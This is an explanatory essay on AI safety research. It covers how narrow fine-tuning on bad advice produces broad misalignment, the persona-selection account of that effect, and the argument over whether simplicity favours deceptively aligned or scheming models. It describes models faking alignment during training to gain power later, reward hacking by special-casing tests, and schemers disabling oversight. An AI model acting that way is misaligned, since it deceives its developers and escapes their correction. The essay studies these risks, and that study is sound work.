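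## Language models fine-tuned on bad advice: a general fault or a narrow one

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

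A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers in general, or only about medicine. Both rules fit the training examples, so inductive bias determines which one the model learns. The narrow rule contains an extra condition, but the general rule changes far more of the model's behaviour, so it isn't obvious which is simpler.

### How researchers produce the effect

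Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate models on each type of answer and tested them on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

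A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and counterfeiting money when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of that training does not fully explain it.

The group also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a score for each answer, which contains much less information than a written example, but it still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues inferred that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

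Reported rates of misalignment should be interpreted with some caution. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that these rates depend on the test questions, the language model that acts as judge, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, so "general misalignment" does not refer to one fixed set of faults.

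### Forcing the fault to stay narrow

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. They first tried to limit the fault to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when only one example in six was bad. With even fewer bad examples, it learned neither the narrow fault nor the general one well.

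They then penalised changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The penalty used KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If one model gives the next token t a probability P(t) and another gives it Q(t), the divergence is

Σₜ P(t) log₂ (P(t) / Q(t))

It is zero when the two models agree. Training minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

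where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the penalty, the group had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as similar ones about other subjects, such as finance.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Less than 5% | 0% |
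| Bad medical advice with a strong KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

A weaker penalty could hide the general fault without removing it. Some models gave misaligned answers to general questions only when the group scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. The group left these models out of its comparison of the two solutions.

### Loss, size and stability

Turner and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions for three ways of changing the model, all applied at layer 24. The simplest is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two are LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which keep the original weight matrix fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank 1, the thin matrices are a single column and a single row, so changing a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix takes 10,000 trained numbers instead of 25 million.

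The group compared efficiency by rescaling each learned change to a range of sizes and measuring the training loss at each. The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

To compare stability, they mixed random noise y into the learned numbers x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

The noise is at right angles to x and has weight ε. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8 times x plus 0.6 times the noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

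The group also took models that had learned the narrow fault, removed the penalty and continued training. All of them became generally misaligned.

This last result is the most informative of the three. A model that had already learned the narrow fault did not keep it once the penalty was removed, which suggests that the narrow fault is not a stable solution in its own right. A lower loss for the general solution would be expected anyway, because its training minimised only the loss on medical advice, while the narrow solution also had to satisfy the penalty.

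Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a less harmful solution, by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that behaved clearly better on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' results, but it is a weak test because all the runs may have reached the same kind of solution.

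### Why the general solution fits better

A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post understood why a generally malicious policy might be simpler, but was surprised that it also fitted the medical examples better. One of the researchers replied that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that the training loss heavily penalises occasional failures of this test.

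Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.8, for a log loss of 0.32 bits. The narrow model gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% its test fails and it gives only 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is twice as high, at 0.64 bits.

The commenter doubted that the test would fail, because language models easily recognise medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. They suggested instead that training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner than it gets past the poor versions of a complicated one. The researcher had presented the explanation as a possibility, and the post doesn't include an experiment to test it.

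Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model may learn to act on that instruction in general more easily than to act on it only when the subject is medicine. The reader had also found it easier to change a model's overall personality than to teach it arbitrary conditions, such as giving good answers only after a password.

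### Simple relative to what the model already knows

The size of the change and its tolerance of noise both measure how much information fine-tuning has to add to the pretrained model. The link is the same one between priors and code lengths that Nowlan and Hinton used. If the prior is a bell curve of width σ centred on the pretrained weights, a change Δ costs

‖Δ‖² / 2σ²

plus a constant, where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A change twice as large therefore costs four times as much. Tolerance of noise matters because, as in singular learning theory, a solution takes fewer bits when its exact values matter less.

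Description length from scratch is a different measure, because it also counts everything the model learned in pretraining. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that an inductive bias should favour what is accessible given the information a learner already has, rather than what is simple in an absolute sense. In one of their examples, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the 14 characters "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy.

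Pretraining can reverse which of two solutions is simpler. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe a malicious character from scratch, including concepts such as harm and deceit, and 50,000 bits to list a set of medical errors. For a learner that starts with nothing, the list is shorter. A pretrained model that already represents the character might need only 20 bits to select it, and perhaps 10 more to restrict it to medicine. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why emergent misalignment provides little evidence about what a prior over programs written from scratch would favour.

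Which solution counts as simpler depends on the measure, even when both are changes to the same pretrained model. The general solution is simpler when measured by the weights, because it changes them less than the narrow one does. But it changes the model's outputs more. Turner and colleagues found that its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, on medical questions as well as general ones.

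### Selecting a character

Turner and colleagues' results do not explain why pretrained models represent general misalignment so efficiently. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offer an answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting human writing requires modelling the people who write it and the people it describes. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant.

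On this view, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. People who put security flaws into someone's program without being asked are more likely to be malicious than people who write sound code, so training on such examples makes the model more likely to simulate a malicious assistant. In its strictest form, the theory treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that the character would give the training answers

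Suppose a generally malicious character starts with 1,000 times the weight of one who is malicious only about medicine. If both are equally likely to give the bad medical answers, those answers do not change the ratio.

Training on good advice about other subjects should quickly reduce the generally malicious character's advantage over the narrow one. If the general character is half as likely to give each good answer, ten such answers reduce its advantage by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But Turner and colleagues' model became generally misaligned even with five good examples for every bad one. Strict Bayesian selection therefore does not explain their result well, and Marks and colleagues also consider it somewhat too strong.

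Evidence from inside the models supports the looser version. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that one of the features strengthened by fine-tuning on bad advice responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

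In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text related to them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62%.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial case in which training selects an existing policy. The researchers first taught a small model to answer as either Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on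 A but fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were the same. Because the researchers had taught the model both characters beforehand, the experiment shows that training can work by selection but doesn't measure how often it does.

The theory also accounts for a method called inoculation prompting. When the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. According to Marks and colleagues, this is because fulfilling a request is not a sign of malice. Another possible explanation is that a model that already writes insecure code on request needs less change to fit the examples. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have used different models and datasets to support the competing explanations of emergent misalignment, and have not tested these explanations against one another.

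### Whether good behaviour also generalises

If training favours broad dispositions that a model already represents, it should favour broadly good ones too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and after 120 examples 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. Training on this unrelated subject was less effective against the narrow fault, as the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

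OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes what may be happening inside these models. Training on bad advice weakens a feature associated with the original assistant, and strengthening that feature again reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Retraining may therefore have restored a character the model already had, which would make it weaker evidence that good behaviour is simple in general.

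How quickly a model recovers may also depend on superficial details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and safe financial advice and at first saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 examples. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

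Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, to make good characters easier for a model to select. They cite Tice and colleagues, who found that models pretrained on more descriptions of well-behaved AI behaved better after later training. The theory also implies that small dishonest habits are risky. For example, training an assistant to say it doesn't know its instructions, when it isn't allowed to reveal them, could make it more willing to lie about other things.

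### A harmful disposition is not yet an objective

None of these experiments shows that a misaligned model is an internal optimiser. Wang and colleagues' 44 questions test what a model says, not whether it would take a series of steps towards a goal. A model can recommend robbing a bank because that is what a villain in a story would say, without searching for plans or representing an objective that the robbery would serve.

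The steering vector supports this point because it adds the same numbers whatever the question, so it can't contain a search procedure of its own. It could still redirect planning abilities the model already has, and a character the model simulates may pursue goals. To show that a misaligned model has an objective, researchers would need evidence that it adapts its actions to reach the same harmful result in different situations.

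Marks and colleagues leave open whether all goal-directed behaviour in AI assistants comes from the characters they simulate. A network might have goals of its own and use the assistant's character to pursue them. It might also learn a simple mechanism that in effect searches over characters, switching between them to keep users engaged, for example, even if none of them has that aim.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters where it can, because deep learning probably has an inductive bias towards adapting abilities a network already has. But networks trained from scratch on chess and Go learned to play to win without any human characters to reuse. The researchers therefore think much longer reinforcement learning after pretraining could give language models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character.

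## The deceptively aligned model: whether simplicity favours it

A language model would be deceptively aligned if it had an objective that belonged to none of its characters and answered well in training so that its developers would not change that objective. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training on a sufficiently complex task will probably produce such models, partly because they are simple. The argument is theoretical. Hubinger presented it in a talk and called it a simplified story about systems that will be much messier in practice.

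Hubinger distinguishes deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. A language model trained on code in which many programmers make the same mistake may repeat it even if it could write the correct code. This is ordinary dishonesty, because the wrong answer serves no further purpose. He illustrates deceptive alignment, the more serious case, with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to keep the child happy, and others, the schemers, want the company for their own ends. A competent schemer behaves in the interview just like a candidate who wants to help.

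### Three models with the same score

Hubinger assumes that training tasks are so varied and difficult that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can score perfectly. This excludes agents like the one that ran to the right in CoinRun, since developers can keep moving the coin until running right stops working. The remaining models all know the training objective and act on it, for different reasons:

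- The internalised model has the training objective as its own internal objective.
- The pointer model has an internal objective that refers to something in its picture of the world, such as "what my developers want", and it works out what that is.
- The deceptive model has some other long-term objective, and follows the training objective for now so that it can pursue its own later.

Hubinger calls the three models internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned, and compares them to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus already wants what God wants, Martin Luther studies the Bible to learn what he should do, and Blaise Pascal obeys because he is afraid of hell.

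The three models give the same outputs throughout training, so inductive bias determines which one training produces. Hubinger asks which model this bias favours if path dependence is low, and which it favours if the order of learning matters.

### What each model has to encode

With low path dependence, a simplicity prior can be compared directly across the finished models. Hubinger measures simplicity by program complexity, and imagines that each model has three parts whose lengths add up:

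length of model = world model + search procedure + internal objective

All three models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so Hubinger treats the first two terms as equal. Only the internal objective differs. The internalised model must contain a full description of the training objective. The pointer model needs only the shortest reference that picks out the right thing in every training situation. The deceptive model can have any objective that extends far enough into the future, so it can have the shortest one, such as collecting gold coins or paperclips.

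Suppose the training objective takes 5,000 bits to describe, a reliable reference to it takes 200, and the shortest long-term objective takes 50. The deceptive model is then 150 bits shorter than the pointer model and 4,950 bits shorter than the internalised one. If the training objective is twice as complex, the internalised model needs 10,000 bits and the pointer model may need more than 200, but the deceptive model still needs 50. Hubinger therefore expects the deceptive model to be the simplest whenever the training objective is complex enough.

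An audience member thought that the deceptive model must be more complex, because it needs its own goal as well as a model of its training. Hubinger replied that the extra work requires more computation, not a longer description. The deceptive model works out what its developers want each time it runs, so this conclusion appears in its activations and takes up no space in its weights. The path-finder in the maze example likewise saves space by calculating the turns instead of storing them.

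This reply assumes that the deceptive model's reasoning adds no complexity. A commenter on the transcript objected that the model's picture of the world must contain the full training objective, and that the model also needs a pointer to it. If so, the deceptive model may be no simpler than the pointer model. Hubinger's account implies that it doesn't have to store a pointer, because any long-term objective gives a good planner a reason to find out what training rewards. That is plausible for a planner that already reasons about its own situation, but a model that doesn't would need extra complexity to encode the habit.

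### Counting the models in each group

Hubinger introduces the comparison with a simpler counting argument. There is essentially one way for a model to want exactly what the developers want. There are several ways for it to point to what they want, just as Luther could have read any of many copies of the Bible. A deceptive model can want almost anything, so there are far more possible deceptive models than models of the other two kinds. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

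Hubinger uses the count as a first approximation to simplicity, because a larger target takes fewer bits to specify. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats the two arguments separately. The report examines whether AI systems will perform well in training in order to gain power later, and Carlsmith calls systems that do this schemers. Schemers are a slightly narrower group than deceptive models, since they must want power for themselves or for other AI systems.

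In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of that report, Carlsmith gives an example of how the two arguments can be confused. If each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be a murderer, and half of them are men, it takes one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man, and many more to establish that the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog. The first hypothesis is "simpler" only in that it is more probable at the outset. Likewise, if schemers are numerous, it may take little evidence to establish that training will produce some schemer, but this does not make any particular schemer's algorithm short.

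The counting argument can nevertheless support the claim that simplicity favours the deceptively aligned model. If very many goals lead to deception, some of them are probably very short, and a learner that favours short programs can select one of those. There is only one intended goal, and it may not be as short.

### When the order of learning matters

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought high path dependence was also plausible. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited the Oxford group's comparison of gradient descent with random sampling, and grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic for a very long time eventually arrives at the exact algorithm regardless of what it did before. Other evidence suggests high path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data found that the copies sometimes handled new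 tasks very differently, and reinforcement learning can succeed in one run and fail in the next with an identical set-up.

If path dependence is high, the length of the finished program matters less than how easily training can reach it. Hubinger starts all three paths from a model that has learned rough substitutes for the training objective, such as moving to the right.

Training reaches the internalised model only if it perfects these substitutes before the model learns much about its own training. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely for a complex objective. Each refinement of a substitute brings a smaller gain than the last, while early in training most improvement comes from learning about the world. Developers also use far more computation for pretraining, which mainly teaches a model about the world, than for fine-tuning. A simple objective, such as predicting the next token, could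 be an exception because the model might learn it perfectly early in training.

On the other two paths, the model learns what its developers want while it is still acting on its substitutes. It then knows more about the training objective than it uses, and training can improve its score by connecting this knowledge to its actions. One way is to replace the substitutes with a pointer, but the pointer is hard to get exactly right. "What this person says", "what the head of the company says" and "what this computer records" agree most of the time, but each is wrong in some situation, and training has to correct these errors one by one.

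Hubinger compares this with a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling that hatches among people will follow a person, and will keep doing so however much it learns about ducks.

The remaining way is to keep the substitute goals but extend them beyond the current episode. For example, the goal of collecting coins in the current episode becomes the goal of collecting them from now on. If the agent understands its training, its existing ability to plan leads it to do whatever training rewards so that it can collect coins later. Hubinger considers this a small change with a large and immediate benefit. Afterwards, the agent's score no longer depends on its goal, so training doesn't push it to replace coins with anything else.

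The ranking is therefore the same under low and high path dependence, with the deceptive model first, the pointer model second and the internalised model last. The deceptive model ranks first under low path dependence because its objective is short, and under high path dependence because it is close to the model that training had already produced.

The second version is weaker than it looks because gradient descent works in small steps, and Carlsmith questions whether every step from an honest model to a scheming one would improve the score. Before a model understands its training, a long-term goal can be a disadvantage, because training penalises the model whenever it gives up immediate reward for something later. Developers could exploit this by training more intensively at that stage.

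Carlsmith also reports an objection he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace. If a deceptive model behaves the same in training whatever its goal is, nothing keeps that goal fixed. Other pressures, such as penalties on the weights, could change it. A model that expected this would have less reason to behave well in training, since doing so would no longer protect its current goal. Hubinger acknowledges that penalties on the weights could change the goal, but otherwise he expects it to stay fixed.

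### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but asks how much simpler, and by what measure. Code length depends on the programming language, and he doubts that the choice of language always makes a negligible difference. He therefore prefers a measure he calls parameter simplicity, which is based on how many parameters a network uses to run an algorithm. Training could plausibly favour algorithms that need fewer parameters, because they leave more free for other work that improves the score.

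Carlsmith first estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept at all. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes no more than about a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal left out honesty would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

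Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to appear honest. The relevant quantity is the extra complexity needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it is not clear that pursuing one takes more parameters than pursuing the other, since an instruction such as "go for that" is equally short in both cases.

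The two goals could still take different numbers of bits to specify if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered database, where early entries have shorter addresses than late ones. Carlsmith doesn't think we should rely on this picture, but he uses it to set a rough upper limit on the difference. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) could give each a different 50-bit address. If the simplest suitable goal for an honest model has an address of about average length, a schemer's goal can have an address at most 50 bits shorter. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

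Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, for example about why they should perform well now and whether it is safe to stop. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. The disadvantage is probably mostly the extra computation, but he notes that the reasoning could also require parameters, in which case Hubinger's comparison omits part of the deceptive model's length.

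Carlsmith gives simplicity arguments little weight of their own, but he still estimates a probability of about 25% that a model will scheme, meaning that it performs well in training largely as part of a strategy for gaining power. The estimate applies to models that are somewhat more capable than humans, consistently pursue goals, understand their situation, and are trained with ordinary methods on long and varied real-world tasks. His main reason is that a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming if it is a good strategy, and he is unsure whether it is.

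### Whether 50 bits is a small number

Whether Carlsmith's fraction is negligible depends on how training turns simplicity into probability. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work, 50 parameters out of a trillion make almost no difference. If each extra bit of description length halves a model's probability, as in Solomonoff induction, a 50-bit advantage makes the simpler model about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The number of parameters in the rest of the model then doesn't affect the comparison, because both models contain them.

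The Oxford group found something close to the second rule in small networks. But they measured function complexity, and three models that behave alike throughout training would have almost the same score.

The second rule is sensitive to its assumptions, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has about a million concepts, each with a 20-bit address. One is the intended objective, and 1,024 others are long-term objectives that would lead the model to deceive. Each deceptive objective is only as simple as the intended one, but together they are 1,024 times as likely, an advantage of 10 bits. Each further row of the table changes one assumption.

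| Assumption | Advantage of deceptive models | Odds of a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 deceptive objectives and one intended objective | 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| The model can encode the intended objective in 64 equivalent ways | 4 bits | 16 to 1 |
| In addition, deceptive reasoning takes 3 bits of code | 1 bit | 2 to 1 |
| Deceptive reasoning takes 15 bits of code instead of 3 | −11 bits | 1 to 2,048 |

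These numbers are invented, but the last change, from 3 bits to 15, amounts to less than two characters of program text. Nobody can estimate the length of a large model's algorithm that precisely. Under such a strict rule, comparing goals while treating everything else as equal can easily give the wrong answer.

A difference in performance could outweigh all these bits of simplicity. By Marty and colleagues' formula, if deceptive reasoning took up enough of a model's capacity to add 0.001 bits to its loss per example, a 50-bit simplicity advantage would offset the added loss only up to 50,000 examples. This is one way to make sense of Carlsmith's guess about the drawbacks of deceptive reasoning. This argument doesn't apply to Hubinger's three models, which are assumed to perform equally well.

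Hubinger did not claim to know the size of the advantage either. He described developers as "some number of bits underwater". He thought a modest intervention, such as combining several models, might be enough if the number was 10, but that developers might have to fundamentally change how they train models if it was 10,000.

### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose, who had earlier disagreed with Hubinger about whether the prior of neural networks is malign, rejects the counting argument altogether. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost never generalise, because a network that has learned the training examples can do almost anything on other inputs, and only a tiny share of the possibilities are correct.

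They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is

19,999^100,000,000

which has about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems removes only about 4,000 of those digits. The share of the remaining functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. The network nevertheless generalised.

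Belrose and Pope cite an experiment to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, and that ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalise well.

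Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument goes wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possible outcomes when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treated every angle at which a die could come to rest as equally likely, rather than each of its six faces, we would predict that dice often land on their corners. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence about how often training will produce one.

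They make a similar reply to the simplicity argument. Networks generalise, even though it might seem simpler to memorise the training data and do something trivial on every other input, such as always giving the same answer. They also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely.

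### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger answered that the overfitting argument counts functions, when it should count the programs or weight settings that produce them. In his example, the data points lie on a straight line. Very many programs produce that line, including all those that contain extra code with no effect. A count of functions treats these programs as one solution, but it includes many ways to memorise the points, because a memorising function can take any values between them.

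Another participant in the discussion gave a numerical example. Suppose a network has room for one megabyte of code. Storing the training data as a table takes half of it and leaves the other half free, which allows 2^4,000,000 different programs. A general algorithm that takes one kilobyte leaves 999 kilobytes free, which allows 2^7,992,000 programs. The general solution therefore has 2^3,992,000 times as many programs, even though it corresponds to only one function.

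When programs are counted in this way, each bit that a program saves doubles the number of ways to fill the remaining space. The count is then a simplicity prior, and it predicts that networks generalise. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay accordingly called the counting and simplicity arguments two sides of the same coin. Specifying helpfulness as the goal takes up some of a program's space, while a program that leaves the goal open can have any of a great many goals.

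This reply justifies counting as a method but does not establish that deceptive models are more numerous. The participant who calculated the number of programs pointed out that a program with two modes, one for training and one for everything else, has to include a test that distinguishes them. The test may take many bits if training closely resembles later use. Hubinger would say that the deceptive model's general understanding of its situation provides the test without adding any bits. As with the pointer, whether the test adds bits depends on what a capable model would contain anyway.

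Critics also noticed that Hubinger's own talk does not count weight settings. He said there is only one internalised model, but a great many weight settings implement the same algorithm. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the idea at a high level. He was happy in principle to count parameter settings in real networks, but thought researchers did not understand them well enough to do it effectively.

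Belrose accepted a version of the argument that uses the actual distribution that developers draw initial weights from, though she would not call it a counting argument because it doesn't treat all outcomes as equally likely. The disagreement about method is therefore smaller than the essay's title suggests. Neither side has a measurement. The Oxford group did measure this distribution, but only for functions with 128 possible inputs, which are too small to contain a model of their own training.

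One commenter argued that a naive count would not have predicted how well moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels worked, since astronomically many strange rules also fit those levels but are more complicated than seeking coins. The reply was that CoinRun agents cannot scheme. For a model that can, every long-term goal fits every training example, because each goal gives it a reason to answer correctly. Successful generalisation in ordinary networks is therefore good evidence against naive counting but much weaker evidence about models that can deceive.

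### Whether a model has a separate goal

Hubinger's calculation treats the internal objective as a separate part that training could replace without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will have such a part. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the model must keep knowledge that would be useful for other goals and cannot specialise in the one it has. Belrose and Pope see a goal as a way of summarising patterns in behaviour, so they think counting possible goals gives no evidence about what training produces.

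They add that even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it in creative ways. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many plans, scores each one with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the system considers more and more plans, it will probably find some, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, that exploit errors in the classifier. But it has no particular tendency to find plans for blackmailing the hospital's managers.

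The Sokoban agent gives this view some support, since much of its goal is built into the filters that start paths at the targets. But deception may not require a separate objective. Another commenter on the essay noted that people have no obvious slot for goals and still sometimes deceive those who evaluate them. A deceptive model would still be possible without a separate objective, but the difference in length between it and an honest model would be spread over the whole network, so Hubinger's formula could no longer be used to tell which is shorter.

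Belrose and Pope also think two properties of real networks count against scheming. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning difficult. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape.

The first point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can continue it over many passes. The second is about smoothness, which is not the same as description length, and language models respond very differently to prompts that differ by a single word.

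Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is conditional on a model that pursues goals and understands its situation, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Someone who doubts that ordinary training would produce such models could accept Carlsmith's estimate and still think scheming unlikely overall.

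### What observed behaviour can show

Current models often get high scores in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. This is dishonest, but it does not show that the model has a long-term objective.

The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025, helps to explain why. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes it as a way to predict which patterns of thought will drive an AI system's behaviour after training. It asks which patterns lead to actions in training that cause training to keep those same patterns. Three kinds do equally well:

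- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or their own continued influence, for its own sake.
- Schemers pursue the same influence as a means to long-term power.
- Kludges combine many narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or passing tests by any available method.

If there is a single best way to behave in training, schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges all behave that way, and all three would exploit a faulty test. Reward hacking is therefore compatible with scheming but does not distinguish a schemer from the other two. They are likely to behave differently in deployment. A capable schemer might try to disable oversight, and a capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to obtain reward. A kludge is less likely to carry out a strategy unlike anything in its training.

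Hubinger's three models don't include kludges, models with a long list of narrow aims, because he assumes training so thorough that narrow substitutes no longer work. Kludges may be common in real training. A long list of narrow aims can take more bits to describe than a single long-term goal, but gradient descent can add the aims one at a time, each with its own small benefit. If most trained models turn out to be kludges, that would suggest that ease of learning matters more than description length.

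Mallen thinks the model is useful, especially in the short to medium term, but that it leaves out how an AI system's own reflection affects what it wants, which may turn out to be the most important influence. He also expects motivations to change during deployment as systems communicate and remember more, much as culture has changed what people want. The system might then eventually act on a different objective from the one a simplicity prior favours at the end of training.

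Even a clear case of deceptive alignment would not show that simplicity produced it. The model might have adopted a deceptive character from its pretraining data, kept a proxy goal from early in training, or learned that deception raised its score. Hubinger's two accounts would also predict the same outward behaviour.

The accounts differ in which goals they predict. Carlsmith points out that if training selects strongly for simple goals and path dependence is low, a schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal, even if that goal has nothing to do with training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest such goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins could end up with it. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and most accounts of scheming describe goals that grew out of training, such as maximising gold things over all time.

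Researchers could compare these predictions if they had a small training environment that sometimes produced deceptive models and a reliable way to identify those models' goals. They could train many networks from different random seeds and vary the complexity of the intended objective. If simplicity drives the result, deception should become more common as the intended objective becomes more complex, and the deceptive models should tend to share a few very simple goals. If the training path matters more, their goals should differ between seeds and resemble whatever each network learned first.

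## The smallest circuit: penalising computation instead of length

Hubinger's deceptive model has a short description because it works out what its developers want on every input instead of storing it, but this takes extra computation. Penalising computation during training might therefore favour an honest model. Christiano's question about circuits is the extreme case, where only the amount of computation matters.

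### Christiano's conjecture

In *Open question*, Christiano suspected that "the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve daemons". Suppose a circuit predicts a person's behaviour and contains an agent that wants something else. On every training input, the agent considers whether to predict well for now and concludes "yes". Suppose the prediction takes 100,000 gates and this reasoning takes another 5,000. An engineer could replace the 5,000 gates with a fixed "yes". The new circuit can never conclude "no", and it makes the same predictions in training with fewer gates, so the original was not the smallest circuit for the task.

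This argument fails for Solomonoff induction because its prior does not penalise computation. Replacing a chain of reasoning with its conclusion saves time but may not shorten the program.

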